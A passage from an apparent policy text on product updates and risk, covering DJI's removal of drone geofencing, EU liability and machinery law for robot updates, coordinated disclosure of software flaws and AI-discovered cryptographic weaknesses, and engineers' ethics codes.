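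The Chinese company DJI accounts for an estimated 90% of hobby drone sales in the United States, according to Gizmodo's *DJI Stops Automatically Blocking Drone Flights Over Airports and Military Bases*. In 2013 it introduced geofencing, software that checks a drone's position against a map and restricts flight in certain areas, initially around airports. Engadget's *DJI will no longer block US users from flying drones* (2025) reports that DJI added more zones in 2015 and 2016, after a drone crashed on the White House lawn. DJI did this voluntarily. A pilot with a good reason to fly in a restricted zone could ask the company to unlock the drone.

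On 13 January 2025, DJI began to remove these restrictions in the United States. DJI (2025) announced that restricted zones would become "Enhanced Warning Zones", based on data from the Federal Aviation Administration (FAA), which regulates American airspace. The app would still alert the pilot but no longer prevent the flight. According to the drone news site DroneXL (2025), a pilot near an airport could dismiss the warning immediately by ticking a box and accepting full responsibility.

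The change was optional, since owners received it only if they pressed "Update" in the app. Making it optional did not protect people in other aircraft, because the pilots who most wanted to enter a restricted zone had the most reason to install it.

DJI mainly argued that the pilot bears final responsibility for a flight. When it introduced geofencing, there were few rules for drones and most people knew little about them. Regulators had since created detailed maps and Remote ID, which has drones broadcast the equivalent of a licence plate. In a second post, DJI added that geofencing delayed lawful flights. Pilots who got instant approval from the FAA's automated system to fly near an airport still had to apply to DJI and wait for its staff to review the request. These delays especially harmed public safety agencies doing lifesaving work. DJI's old map also didn't always match the FAA's,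 which confused pilots.

DJI described geofencing as a tool for education, never for enforcement, which is hard to reconcile with its account of staff reviewing applications and issuing licences to fly. It also reported "no evidence of increased risk" from the same change in Europe, which began in January 2024, but gave no figures.

The FAA's position is close to DJI's. Engadget notes that the agency requires only that operators receive a warning about restricted areas. The FAA holds operators accountable for unsafe flights, and in 2026 it made legal action mandatory when a drone endangers the public, violates airspace restrictions or helps someone commit another crime. The FAA's *Trump's Transportation Secretary Sean P. Duffy Unveils New Rule* describes a rule proposed in May 2026 that would restrict drone flights over critical infrastructure. If a drone entered a restricted area, the site's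 operator could call the police, and the authorities could use Remote ID to find the pilot. These measures mostly deal with the pilot once the drone is in the air, whereas geofencing could stop the drone from taking off.

Critics of the update thought this difference mattered. Brendan Schulman, DJI's former head of policy, wrote that there was "substantial evidence" that automatic geofencing had contributed significantly to aviation safety. A former member of a counter-drone team, writing for Commercial UAV News, conceded that pilots could still fly in the zones by getting an unlocking code or hacking the software. But the writer recalled dozens of occasions when the team saw someone switching a drone on and off, trying to work out why the motors wouldn't start. The delay gave police time to find the pilot before take-off.

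Remote ID is a poor substitute for that delay. Pilots can switch it off on drones under 250 grams, and the former team member expected many owners of older drones not to comply with the rule. ASSURE's *Small Unmanned Aircraft System (sUAS) Traffic Analysis* (2025), an FAA-sponsored university study, found that most flights were too short for the authorities to have much chance of intervening. Hunterbrook's *China’s DJI, World’s Largest Drone Manufacturer, No Longer Blocks Flights Over Airports* objected on security grounds that anyone can buy a Mavic 3 Pro at an ordinary electronics shop and that Ukrainian forces use the same model as a bomber. An attacker who can fit a drone with grenades could probably also defeat its geofencing, so the update matters more for careless or impulsive pilots than for armed groups.

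### What happened to incursions afterwards

ASSURE predicted that the change would probably increase flights into protected airspace, but its measurements ended in November 2024, before the change. They show that geofencing had not prevented unauthorized flights. Near the airport at Terre Haute, Indiana, the researchers could match only 121 of 376 flights to an approval from the FAA's automated system. Some of the other 255 may have had a different kind of permission.

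On 9 January 2025, four days before the update, a small DJI drone hit a firefighting aircraft during the Los Angeles fires. It tore a hole in the aircraft's wing and put it out of service for about five days. The pilot's lawyers argued that geofencing had failed to stop him, so the case is evidence of the old system's limits. The collision has nevertheless become a popular argument against the update, and DroneXL (2026) called it a real-world test of DJI's new policy.

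DroneXL also reports that the US Forest Service counted 218 drone sightings over wildfires in 2025, compared with 125 in the previous seven years combined. Two Los Angeles fires accounted for 184 of them, and at least one of those fires was burning before the update. That leaves 34 sightings elsewhere, almost twice the earlier average of about 18 a year. The increase could come from the update, a worse fire season or better detection.

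The airport figures suggest, if anything, that drone sightings fell after the update. *FAA Data Shows Drone Sightings Near Airports Nearly Doubled in Second Quarter* (Magill, 2026) reports 617 sightings from April to June 2025 and 601 in the same months of 2026. Both periods followed the update, so comparing them can't show its immediate effect. The article's only figure from before the update is 382 sightings in the last quarter of 2019, compared with 304 in the last quarter of 2025. A comparison across six years is weak evidence, and so are the sighting reports themselves. In June 2026 an airline crew reported a possible drone near Newark, but investigators found no evidence of an unauthorised one.

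*More Than 300 Drones Seized Near World Cup Venues* (Walsh, 2026) covers later incursions, during the first two weeks of the tournament that began on 11 June 2026. Nobody knows how many of those drones the old system would have kept on the ground. To measure the update's effect, researchers would need to count DJI flights in the same restricted areas for a year before it and a year after. Without such a study, neither DJI's reassurance nor its critics' prediction has much support.

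DJI's reasons also justify a smaller change than the one it made. It could have adopted the FAA's map and automatically unlocked drones for pilots with FAA approval, which would have ended most of the delays. It could still have kept the lock over prisons, nuclear plants and active wildfires, where few hobbyists have reason to fly.

### Reviewing an update to the four-legged robot

Suppose the developer of the four-legged robot plans an update that would let the robot follow any person the owner selects on a screen and let the payload port accept commands from outside software. Both functions have good uses. A technician could have the robot carry tools behind her, and a gas sensor could steer the robot towards a leak.

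The review starts with the harm that the update makes newly possible. An owner can already use the remote control to make the robot follow someone, but has to steer the whole time. With the update, he could select a former partner outside her office and the robot would follow her on its own. Under the general risk method, the likelihood rating for this misuse would rise from medium to high. The marginal risk is smaller, because some consumer drones can already follow people.

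The follow function and the port are more dangerous in combination. If outside software can read the position of the person the robot is following, a device on the payload mount can keep itself pointed at that person. This is a nuisance if the device is a camera, but if it is a gun, the robot would be doing much of the aiming. Separate teams reviewing the follow function and the port might each approve their part and miss the combined risk.

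The developer then has to consider who already owns the robot. It has sold 10,000 robots, half of them through resellers who kept no useful records. If one owner in 2,000 would use the robot to stalk someone, sending the update to every owner gives the new function to five such people. The developer doesn't know who they are, and it is too late to refuse to sell them a robot.

The developer can still decide who gets the function. Suppose 1,000 of 10,000 owners apply, including all five would-be stalkers, since they want it badly. If a check of each applicant's identity and purpose turns away three of the five and wrongly rejects 2% of the honest applicants, two would-be stalkers get the function and about 20 honest owners are refused it. Most of the 9,000 owners who didn't apply lose nothing, because they never wanted it.

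A design change might work better than a check. The robot could be designed to follow only someone carrying a small radio tag paired with it. The technician would clip the tag to her belt, but a stalker would have to hide one in his victim's bag. The tag could beep when it has been away from its owner for a while, as some luggage trackers do.

To withdraw the update, the developer needs the robot to be connected and its owner to cooperate. An owner who likes the new function can keep the robot offline or refuse the next update. The developer should therefore build withdrawal into the first release, for example by requiring the robot to get fresh permission every 30 days to use the risky function. If permission lapses, the robot loses only that function and can still walk home. An interface is harder to withdraw because businesses may already depend on it.

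| Part of the update | Who gets it | How the developer can withdraw it |
|---|---|---|
| Following a person who carries a paired tag | Every owner | A later update, if the owner installs it |
| Following anyone the owner selects | Verified users with a clear need, such as security firms | Permission expires after 30 days |
| Outside software reads the robot's battery level and temperature | Every owner | Rarely necessary |
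| Outside software steers the robot | Verified integrators | The developer cancels the integrator's digital key |
| Outside software reads the position of the person being followed | Nobody | Not released |

The developer should also release security fixes in a separate update. Otherwise, owners who don't want the new functions may go without the fixes.

### Updates under the EU's Product Liability Directive

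The European Union's Product Liability Directive, *Directive (EU) 2024/2853 of the European Parliament and of the Council* (2024), covers products, including software, that companies place on the market from 9 December 2026. It makes manufacturers strictly liable to people injured by a defective product, meaning one that lacks the safety that a person is entitled to expect or that the law requires.

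Manufacturers can usually escape this liability by proving that the defect probably arose after the product went on the market. They lose that defence if the defect comes from software within their control, including an update, or from the lack of an update needed to keep the product safe. Updates are within manufacturers' control if they supply them or authorise others to do so. Manufacturers also keep control for as long as they are able to send updates.

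A developer that adds a defective follow function, removes a safeguard or installs a worse AI model therefore can't defend itself by pointing out that the robot was safe when it was sold. It has a better defence if the defect is in outside software connected through an open interface. According to the Directive's recitals, which explain the binding articles, a manufacturer doesn't consent to outside components merely by making it technically possible to connect them. The maker of the outside software may then be the one liable. But courts must also consider the foreseeable effect of other products that people will connect, so an interface that lets any program override the robot's emergency stop could itself be a defect.

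Robots sold before 9 December 2026 mostly remain under the 1985 directive. A later update that amounts to a "substantial modification" could bring a robot under the new rules, because the recitals treat a substantially modified product as new. Such a modification also restarts the ten-year limit on claims.

### Planned updates under the Machinery Regulation

The European Union's Machinery Regulation, *Regulation (EU) 2023/1230 of the European Parliament and of the Council* (2023), sets safety requirements that manufacturers must meet before sale, whereas liability rules apply after someone is hurt. The regulation applies from 20 January 2027. It defines machinery as parts joined "for a specific application", which is an awkward description of a general-purpose platform, although a robot that can already walk and film when sold probably qualifies. It largely leaves aircraft to aviation law,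 so it would do little about a change like DJI's.

Under the Regulation, anyone who substantially modifies a machine takes on the manufacturer's duties, including reassessing whether the machine meets the requirements. Private owners who alter their own machines for their own use are exempt. A substantial modification can be digital, but it must be one "which is not foreseen or planned by the manufacturer". Read in the ordinary way, this excludes a manufacturer's own planned updates. The definition fits an integrator that rewrites the robot's walking software much better than a developer that releases a new version.

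The wording doesn't settle when the manufacturer must have planned the change. A developer plans every update before releasing it, so if planning at any time were enough, none of its updates could be a substantial modification. If the plan had to exist when the robot was sold, a follow function that the developer thought of two years later could count as one. The Product Liability Directive has its own definition for products without a threshold in safety law, which depends on whether the manufacturer foresaw the change in its *initial* risk assessment. The Machinery Regulation would be clearer if it also used the word "initial".

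The Law Society of Ireland's *The EU's Machinery Directive is being updated* welcomes the definition as clearer than the old machinery law, which left manufacturers and national bodies to judge for themselves. It is clearer for factories that alter their machines, but another condition excludes many hazardous updates by robot developers. The change must create a hazard or increase a risk that requires either new guards or protective devices that involve changing the safety controls, or measures to keep the machine stable or strong. A robot updated to follow people may need none of these.

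The Regulation still applies in part to planned updates. The manufacturer must try to eliminate risks throughout the machine's foreseeable lifetime, including risks from digital modifications it foresees, so it has to assess a planned follow function before selling the robot. If it later has reason to believe that the robot doesn't comply with the rules, it must correct, withdraw or recall the robot. The robot must also record changes to its software, which could help investigators establish whether a hazardous update was running when someone got hurt.

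### Whether these rules reach deliberate misuse

Suppose a man uses the robot's follow function to stalk a former partner, and she develops a medically recognised anxiety disorder. The Product Liability Directive covers that injury, though it wouldn't cover an invasion of privacy alone. She would have difficulty proving a defect, because the robot worked as its developer designed it to.

Courts must consider the reasonably foreseeable use of a product. The recitals extend this to some misuse, such as misuse by a distracted worker or a child, but they describe it as the result of "lawful and readily predictable human behaviour". Stalking is predictable but unlawful, so it falls outside that description. The victim's best argument is that the public is entitled to expect a robot not to follow an unwilling stranger for hours, whatever its owner intends. A court could accept this, since it must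 consider all the circumstances and recitals don't bind it as the articles do. If it found a defect, the stalker's crime wouldn't reduce the developer's liability to her.

The outcome is much clearer if a stranger hacks the robot through a security flaw. The recitals give this as an example of a third party's act that leaves the manufacturer fully liable, provided the flaw made the product defective.

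The Machinery Regulation makes a similar distinction. Control systems must withstand "reasonably foreseeable malicious attempts from third parties", which plainly covers hackers but probably not the robot's owner. But the regulation's definition of foreseeable misuse doesn't include the word "lawful", and manufacturers must design machines "to prevent abnormal use if such use would engender a risk". An authority could read these provisions to cover an owner who uses the robot to attack someone. Manufacturers will probably follow technical standards instead, and the European standards bodies' guidance generally excludes deliberate unlawful use from the analysis.

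Neither law, then, reliably covers a hazardous update that works as designed when an owner uses it to commit a crime. The victim may have a better chance with a negligence claim under national law, which the Directive still allows.

### Removing functions from products people own

A developer that can add functions remotely can also remove them. DJI did something similar whenever it added a no-fly zone, because pilots who received the new map could no longer fly there. If stalkers started using a robot's follow function, the developer could delete that function from every connected robot overnight.

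EU law gives developers some reason to withdraw hazardous functions through updates. A developer that can repair a dangerous product with an update, but doesn't, may be liable for the resulting harm. According to the recitals, supplying an update doesn't in itself show that the earlier version was defective, so a developer can withdraw a function without conceding liability in a future lawsuit. But because the ability to send updates counts as control, developers also have a perverse incentive to sell robots they can't update, which could limit their liability for later defects but would leave them unable to repair the robots.

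Owners can reasonably object to losing a function they paid for. A farmer who bought the robot because it carried tools behind him has lost part of what he bought, through no fault of his own. A refund would help, but he still couldn't do a job that depended on the function that morning. Removing the function for 975 honest users to stop two stalkers is also much harder to defend if the developer's records could identify the stalkers.

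DJI raised a different objection about its own geofencing, which let the company delay flights the FAA had approved because pilots also needed DJI's permission. A robot maker with the same power could use it for purposes unrelated to safety. It could remove a function to sell it back as a subscription, or disable robots in a country to please that country's government, and owners couldn't easily check the real reason.

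Removing functions can also make products less secure. Owners who expect the next update to take something away may stop installing updates and so miss security fixes. This can also endanger other people, since a hacked robot can injure a passer-by.

These objections are weakest when the function could kill someone and few owners need it, as with software that helps a robot aim a gun. In less urgent cases, the developer should tell owners what it plans to remove and why, give them time to adapt, and let verified users keep the function. It should also offer everyone else a refund, so that using safety as a pretext for removing functions would cost the developer money.

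## Disclosing dangerous capabilities and flaws

Developers often learn about flaws in their products from outsiders such as security researchers. An outsider who finds a flaw has to decide whom to tell and when, because the information that helps the developer repair the product with an update also helps an attacker break into it.

### Report privately, fix, then publish

Security researchers usually practise coordinated disclosure, which means telling those who can fix or defend against a danger before telling the public. The researcher sends the maker a private report with enough detail to reproduce the flaw, and the two agree on a publication date, often about 90 days away. The maker writes, tests and releases a fix, and the researcher then publishes an account of the flaw.

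Publishing a flaw is useful even after the fix is out, because it gives customers a reason to install the fix and lets other makers check for the same mistake. A publication deadline also stops a maker from ignoring an embarrassing report. But attackers read the account too, or work out the flaw by comparing the product before and after the fix, so customers who update slowly are in the most danger in the days that follow.

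A leak can upset this schedule. An estimated 70% of websites use the programming language PHP. Security researchers audited it with OpenAI and Google models and reported two critical flaws, and PHP shipped emergency fixes on 21 October 2026, according to *PHP rushes out emergency patches* (The Next Web, 2026). But word of the flaws leaked early, and many people feared that attackers using AI would exploit them before they were fixed. *PHP2Shell postmortem* (TechTarget, 2026) reports that the BBC, the Wikimedia Foundation and others temporarily limited access to their sites.

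While a flaw is secret, the developer can take an extra week to test the fix. Once news of it spreads, attackers can use that week to find and exploit the flaw, but a rushed fix may break the websites it is meant to protect. AI makes this worse because an attacker who hears even a vague rumour can use a model to search the affected program for the flaw.

By 26 October attackers had broken into a researcher's deliberately vulnerable decoy servers, but nobody had reported mass exploitation, according to *PHP2Shell exploitation confirmed, but mass attacks remain elusive* (SC Media UK, 2026). The flaws may have been harder to exploit than people feared, or the fast response may have worked. Either way, the leak disrupted the organisations that had to restrict their sites.

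### More reports than anyone can fix

Coordinated disclosure assumes that the maker has time to act on a report. Anthropic keeps a public ledger of flaws that its models have found in open-source software, which often depends on volunteers. In November, VulnCheck, a security company that has checked the ledger regularly, counted 217 flaws marked fixed and 4,866 more reported to maintainers. *Anthropic's Glasswing Finds Many Security Flaws Yet Delivers Few Fixes* (Poireault, 2026) also reports this count. The table compares it with Garrity's (2026) September count in *The Anthropic Glasswing Receipts Are Starting to Trickle In*.

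| | September 2026 | November 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Possible flaws found by Anthropic's models | 26,153 | 37,966 |
| Entries in the public ledger | 2,736 | 7,349 |
| Reported to maintainers, not marked fixed | 2,096 | 4,866 |
| Marked fixed | 202 | 217 |
| Withdrawn | 245 | 419 |
| Duplicates | 2 | 1,654 |

In about two months, Anthropic's models produced nearly 12,000 more findings, while the ledger recorded 15 more fixes. Only about 4% of the flaws reported to maintainers were marked fixed.

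These numbers probably make the situation look worse than it is. Cornelißen's *Glasswing* (2026) checked VulnCheck's criticism against Anthropic's own figures and found only part of it justified. Companies such as Microsoft and Cisco also use Anthropic's model to find flaws in their own products, and their repairs don't appear in the ledger. The ledger may also be out of date. VulnCheck's *After 7-months, Glasswing Overwelms Maintainers with Underwhelming Findings* (2026) counts 442 entries crediting Anthropic in the public catalogue of software flaws, about twice the number the ledger marks as fixed. Software makers often publish such an entry together with a fix. EconoTimes' *Anthropic Says It Fixed More Than 18,000 Internal Security Issues* (2026) reports that the number of confirmed patches had risen to 629 by the end of November, which is still only about 12% of the 5,087 flaws it lists.

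The delay begins before a report reaches a maintainer. Anthropic's staff had reviewed only about 6,000 of more than 29,000 possible flaws, according to the company's *Launching an opt-in vulnerability-finding service for open-source software* (2026). Its new service scans projects whose maintainers sign up. VulnCheck objects that this moves the work of checking onto the maintainers, and reports that curl's maintainers rejected 19 of 34 published reports about the widely used data transfer tool. Yet outside reviewers had confirmed 94.2% of the findings they examined, according to EconoTimes' *Anthropic Dashboard Lists 37,966 Vulnerability Candidates, 6,009 Confirmed Valid* (2026). The two figures don't contradict each other, because they cover different sets of reports, but a maintainer who has to reject more than half of what arrives will reasonably care more about the rejection rate.

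EconoTimes also reports that Anthropic plans a 30-day disclosure period for serious flaws from January 2027. Suppose a volunteer project receives 40 valid reports at once and can repair 10 a month. The finder would publish 10 unrepaired flaws under a 90-day deadline and 30 under a 30-day deadline. The argument for the shorter period is that attackers may use models to find the same flaws within weeks, in which case waiting longer protects nobody. That is plausible for large companies with staff on call. For volunteers, the finder should first make the work manageable by sending the worst flaws, each with a tested fix, and holding back the rest until the project can deal with them.

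### Unitree and the Bluetooth flaw

Some makers handle even a single serious report badly. IEEE Spectrum reported in September 2025 that two security researchers, Andreas Makris and Kevin Finisterre, had found a flaw in the Bluetooth connection on several of Unitree's four-legged and humanoid robots. An attacker within wireless range could take complete control of a robot, which could then infect others nearby. The researchers first contacted Unitree in May but made little progress. The company stopped replying in July, and the researchers published the flaw on 20 September.

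Unitree publicly acknowledged the problem about nine days later, saying it had completed most of the fixes and would send them to customers soon. If so, either it had been working on them without telling the researchers, or it could have made them months earlier. Either would be a failure of disclosure, since researchers who hear nothing have to assume that no one is working on a fix.

The researchers had waited about four months, longer than the usual 90 days, so their decision to publish was reasonable. Their decision to include working attack code is harder to defend, because owners had no fix to install. A warning with a video demonstration would have put nearly as much pressure on the company. But code lets owners and other researchers check that a flaw is real, which matters when the maker is silent.

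Unitree's sales through resellers also make it harder to warn owners about a flaw. A robot maker should therefore publish an address for security reports, give someone the authority to act on them, and offer every owner, including people who bought the robot second-hand, a way to receive warnings.

### When there is no patch

Suppose a developer tests a new AI model and finds that it can design poisons that doctors can't treat. This is a dangerous capability, not a product flaw, and the usual disclosure routine doesn't work for it.

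If a model can help someone make a poison, its developer can restrict the model, for instance by limiting that capability to verified users, but no update can make people resistant to the poison. Chemical suppliers could watch for suspicious orders, hospitals could stock equipment, and police could look for people trying to make it, but each would need different information and none could remove the danger alone. Other AI companies would also need to know, because they may be a few months from the same capability.

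Publishing a finding may help an attacker. Rivals and hostile states that read about a model's capability learn that it is possible, which may persuade them to spend money trying to reproduce it. If the report is detailed, they also learn how. For a software flaw, this problem mostly disappears once customers have installed the fix, but there may never be a safe date for publishing everything about a capability.

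### A 2024 plan for reporting capabilities

A June 2024 proposal would have the US government run a system for reporting AI capabilities that seriously threaten public safety or security, modelled loosely on coordinated disclosure. These capabilities include helping non-experts make chemical, biological or nuclear weapons, automating powerful cyberattacks, and evading human control.

Reports, some compulsory and others voluntary, would come from "finders", mainly the companies that build the most advanced models but also independent researchers. A coordinator, a government office chosen by Congress, would sort the reports and pass the important ones to "defenders", mostly government agencies organised in working groups with a lead agency for each type of risk. The proposal also asks developers to accept reports from outside researchers about their models and to plan how they would respond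 to a dangerous finding.

Defenders could then prepare before the capability became public. Agencies could test how serious it was and strengthen whatever it threatened. AI companies could add safeguards, and firms that rent out computing power could keep records and refuse service to customers who broke the rules.

The proposal describes two hypothetical cases. In one, a developer finds before release that its model is good at cyberattacks, and the government and AI developers use the same ability to find and repair weaknesses in critical infrastructure. In the other, improvements to an open-source biology tool make it much better at designing pathogens. In that case, the government can only follow progress and gradually develop countermeasures. Early warning is more useful in the cyber case because defenders can act within months and can use the dangerous capability themselves.

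If the definition of what must be reported is vague and companies fear penalties for missing something, they will report everything, and the coordinator may overlook an important report. Companies that fear their reports will be used against them in court will report as little as they can. The proposal therefore calls for shared terms and a common way of ranking reports. It also assumes that developers can reliably test for dangerous capabilities, which is optimistic given that even the large trial with biology novices was inconclusive.

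The coordinator would also hold a file of the most dangerous things AI can do, which foreign spies would badly want. It could reduce the harm from a theft by collecting only what defenders need. For example, a health agency has to know what kind of poison to prepare for, but not which prompts got an AI to help make it.

The United States has since adopted parts of this idea, though not as a single open system. The proposal started from a 2023 executive order that required developers to report on their most powerful models, but President Trump revoked that order in January 2025. State laws now require incident reports, but those mostly come after something has gone wrong. Companies do take dangerous findings to the federal government before release. *The NSA's secret scramble to slow down AI* (VandeHei, 2026) reports that the National Security Agency (NSA) examines unreleased models more thoroughly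 than the public knew, sometimes delays them, and in some ways resembles "a secret regulatory regime". If that is right, the government now has an agency that receives reports, but no published rules about who must report, who else may see the reports, and who must act on them.

### What the AI companies found in cryptography

Findings in cryptography, the mathematics that protects payments and private messages, tested these arrangements in 2026. Some were safe to publish. In July, Anthropic's *Discovering cryptographic weaknesses with Claude* (2026) described an attack that significantly weakened HAWK, a method for digital signatures, and a new attack on a simplified version of AES, a widely used cipher. Neither attack affected a system in use, so publishing them informed cryptographers without giving attackers a target.

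Other findings were more sensitive. Anthropic, OpenAI and, to a lesser extent, Google had been talking privately to the government since the summer, according to VandeHei. They reported particular flaws to the NSA, which both breaks codes and protects government communications, and to the Center for AI Standards and Innovation. They also warned both that they were progressing much faster than expected on the mathematics behind encryption. They had not broken encryption, but believed they plausibly could with enough computing power.

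The NSA then reportedly asked OpenAI and Anthropic to stop this cryptography research and limit any further work to a small team in close contact with the agency, according to a New York Times account relayed in Faisal's *NSA Asked OpenAI and Anthropic to Pause Cryptography Research, NYT Reports* (2026). *US NSA weighing restrictions on AI-powered cryptography work* (2026), a Reuters story published by Geo News, adds that Google paused too. Its sources dated Anthropic's pause to October and Google's to November.

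Some kind of request seems likely, though its terms remain uncertain. Several news organisations reported one, and OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, publicly accepted that the government should decide "who sees what when" in this field. But the sources for the pause are anonymous, and VandeHei found it unclear whether every company complied. *NSA says it isn't slowing AI* (Barrett, 2026) also reports that the NSA denied on 8 December that it was slowing AI.

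On 2 December, the NSA and two other federal cybersecurity bodies officially told the public that AI companies had disclosed discoveries affecting some cryptography in use, but that these posed no "immediate and widespread threat". *Feds* (Matishak and Martin, 2026) reports that the NSA also urged operators of classified and military networks to move faster to post-quantum cryptography, which uses algorithms designed to withstand future quantum computers.

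On 5 December, Anthropic (2026) and OpenAI said in a joint statement that their researchers, while testing unreleased models, had separately found weaknesses in some of the cryptography that protects the internet. The researchers had promptly reported the weaknesses and consulted the government on what to disclose and when. The weaknesses do not affect the new post-quantum standards. The companies had restricted access to the findings and tightened security around their strongest models, and they would not publish their methods or exact timelines. They were also adding safeguards to stop their models from helping anyone develop new attacks, but they did not announce a pause.

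The companies thus followed the early steps of coordinated disclosure, but the last step, publication after a fix, may be years away. Nobody can patch a weakness in the mathematics, so every organisation that uses the affected methods has to replace them. Anthropic and OpenAI plan to finish their own replacement in the first half of 2027. Matishak and Martin describe an executive order from June 2026 that gives US agencies until 2030 or 2031 to replace the methods in their most important systems and until 2035 for the rest. Replacement doesn't protect messages that an adversary has already copied and stored in the hope of reading them later.

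### What partial secrecy did

Neither the government nor the companies named the affected algorithms. Johnson (2026), in *OpenAI, Anthropic say their nonpublic cryptography research presents no ‘immediate threat’*, calls the disclosure messy and confusing, and describes how the missing details led to increasingly dire speculation, including fears that banks would be vulnerable within days or weeks. The price of bitcoin, which depends on cryptography, fell sharply.

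Anthropic added to the confusion on 30 November by publishing a separate paper on lattices, the mathematics behind some of the new post-quantum standards. Many people confused it with the secret findings. Anthropic had first shown the paper to the government and to outside cryptographers, who judged it interesting but not a threat to cryptography in use. Experts quickly assessed the open paper but not the secret findings. That comparison slightly overstates the benefit of openness, because Anthropic published the finding that was safe to publish.

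The security expert Christopher Soghoian thinks the silence did real damage. In *Silence at NIST, Panic on X* (2026), he argues that panic could push organisations into replacing their cryptography in a rush, which costs more than a planned replacement and can take down important systems. As he understands it, experts who knew the details were sworn to secrecy. The National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), which sets civilian cryptography standards, published one short statement that named no algorithms.

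The silence may not have kept much from capable attackers either. Filippo Valsorda, who maintains a respected cryptography library, looked at which algorithms the NSA had told operators to remove and inferred which widely used one was probably affected. If one expert could do this from public documents within days, a foreign intelligence agency could too. Valsorda may be wrong, and the NSA's guidance doesn't state that any algorithm is broken, but advice on defending against a weakness nearly always gives some clue to what it is.

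It would probably have been better to name the affected family of algorithms and give an honest estimate of the urgency, while keeping the method secret. Attackers would have learned little they couldn't guess, and a hospital's technicians would have known which systems to replace first. Soghoian also recommends briefing cryptographers and leaving them free to talk, and having NIST speak for the government on the matter instead of the NSA.

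### Whether to slow the research

Shafi Goldwasser, who won the Turing Award for work on the foundations of cryptography, considers responsible disclosure essential when defenders need time. In *In the age of AI and quantum computing, we need more cryptography*, Goldwasser (2026) also welcomes closer work between AI companies, security agencies and cryptographers, but she opposes slowing discovery. People trust a cryptographic system because experts have tried for years to break it and failed. If legitimate researchers stop trying, adversaries can still carry on, because nobody can confine a mathematical discovery to one country or a few laboratories. Goldwasser discloses that she co-founded a company that sells encryption products, so she isn't a neutral party, though her argument doesn't depend on that interest.

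The argument for a pause is that nobody can steal a discovery that hasn't been made. VandeHei reports that some intelligence officials feared China might steal the companies' work and use it to break encryption. Goldwasser's distinction between discovering and disclosing is less clear if a company can't keep its discoveries secret, because making a discovery then risks disclosing it.

A pause also loses time, however. One of Reuters' sources said Anthropic had lost nearly two months and noted that some estimates place Chinese models only 90 days behind American ones, according to Geo News. On those figures, the pause used about two-thirds of the lead. Replacing cryptography takes years, so defenders need to learn as early as possible which methods are weak. A short pause to secure the laboratories could be worth the delay if it had a stated purpose and an end date. An indefinite pause would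 mostly delay American defenders in learning about those weaknesses.

The NSA was also considering longer-lasting rules that might require security clearances for sensitive work and let the agency see significant findings first, according to Geo News. Many researchers at these companies are foreign, and some could lose access to their own results. Soghoian told Reuters that "there is no way to maintain a monopoly over math."

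Giving the government the first look at a finding is close to what the 2024 proposal recommended, but the choice of agency matters. The proposed coordinator would pass reports to defenders, whereas the NSA also breaks codes and so has a reason to keep a useful weakness secret. The best argument for the NSA is VandeHei's, that no other federal agency has the skill and staff to deal with an unexpected encryption crisis. That is a reason to let the NSA assess a finding, but not to let it decide alone who else hears about it. Requiring every report to go to NIST as well within a few days would retain the NSA's expertise and remove much of its incentive to withhold findings.

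### Screening papers and gating code

Researchers face the same choice when they publish. *Dual use of artificial-intelligence-powered drug discovery* (Urbina and colleagues, 2022) reports an experiment in which the drug-design program MegaSyn proposed toxins, but leaves out the molecules and other details that would have helped someone repeat it. The researchers conceded that they could delete the molecules but not the knowledge of how to recreate them. A specialist could guess the main step from the paper, since the warning made no sense without it. Withholding the rest still kept a list of poisons away from people who couldn't have produced one themselves.

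Righetti and Boulanin point to this paper as a model for robotics, where they want the community to moderate the spread of high-risk material. BioRxiv and medRxiv, which host biology and medical papers before peer review, screen submissions for biosecurity and health risks. Robotics papers undergo no comparable check, and nothing encourages roboticists to assess the risks before uploading code. Yet an individual can build a mobile weapon, unlike a nuclear one, from open-source designs and shop-bought parts.

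Screening would also catch harmless work. Suppose a server receives 2,000 robotics papers a month, 10 of which would substantially help someone build a weapon. Screeners who catch 8 of those and wrongly stop 2% of the others would hold up about 40 harmless papers. The burden is modest if a flag leads to a week's delay and a conversation about removing a few details, but heavy if it leads to rejection. Rejected authors may also just post the paper on their own website.

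Code deserves more attention than papers because it is easier to misuse. Righetti and Boulanin list several options between full openness and secrecy. Researchers can release a project in stages and watch for misuse, publish a version with fewer functions, or give access only to trusted people who accept terms of use. For example, a group that writes software for steering drones by camera could publish its method and results but give the finished program only to applicants it has vetted. An army could rebuild the program from the paper, so restricting access would mainly stop individuals and small groups.

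Advocates of open science object that restricting access keeps out people with legitimate uses. Open software lets a student at a poor university work with the same tools as a rich laboratory, and lets others check results. Those who control access will tend to trust applicants from famous institutions. Openness can also improve security. In 2024 someone hid a backdoor in XZ Utils, a program that many Linux systems include, and an engineer from outside the project found it because he could examine the code. Righetti and Boulanin accept much of this, and consider closing research indiscriminately "a very damaging response".

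Gating therefore makes most sense for the small amount of code that is finished, easy to use and clearly helpful for attacking people. Even then, one approved user can post a copy online, and the developers can't recall it. They should assume this will happen eventually and leave out any function whose release they would regret.

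## When engineers and companies refuse

Refusal here means a decision by an engineer, team or company not to build, sell, update or release something, which includes leaving a dangerous function out of a product. A company may lose business by refusing, and an employee may lose their job. Engineers who object to a project often consult their professional code of ethics first.

### What the professional codes require

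The code of ethics of the National Society of Professional Engineers (NSPE), an American society for licensed engineers, requires members to "hold paramount the safety, health, and welfare of the public" and to act as "faithful agents or trustees" for their employers. NSPE's ethics board weighed both duties in *Design of Safe and Lethal Munitions Handling Equipment*, a case about weapons work. If an employer overrules an engineer's judgment in a way that endangers life or property, the engineer must warn the employer and notify any other appropriate authority. Engineers must withdraw from a project in narrower circumstances, such as when a client insists on plans that don't meet engineering standards. A robot with a well-made payload mount meets those standards even if a customer later attaches a rifle to it, so that rule wouldn't require its engineers to withdraw.

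The IEEE, the main professional body for electrical and electronics engineers, revised its code of ethics in 2020. Members promise to "disclose promptly factors that might endanger the public or the environment". The code doesn't specify whom they should tell or require them to withdraw from the work.

The 2018 code of the ACM, a society for computing professionals, requires members to report signs of risk that might lead to harm. Members may need to blow the whistle if their leaders do nothing, but the code warns that careless reports can also do harm. It also says that if a system's future risks can't be reliably predicted, developers should reassess them frequently or not deploy the system. The code makes a member's own ethical judgment "the final guide in deciding whether to work on the assignment", which is the clearest permission to refuse in the three codes.

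The codes mostly require engineers to consider harm and warn people about it. None obliges an engineer to refuse work merely because some buyers may misuse the result. The codes also have limited force, because many people who build AI models don't belong to any of these societies and don't need a licence to do their jobs.

### The engineer and the munitions loader

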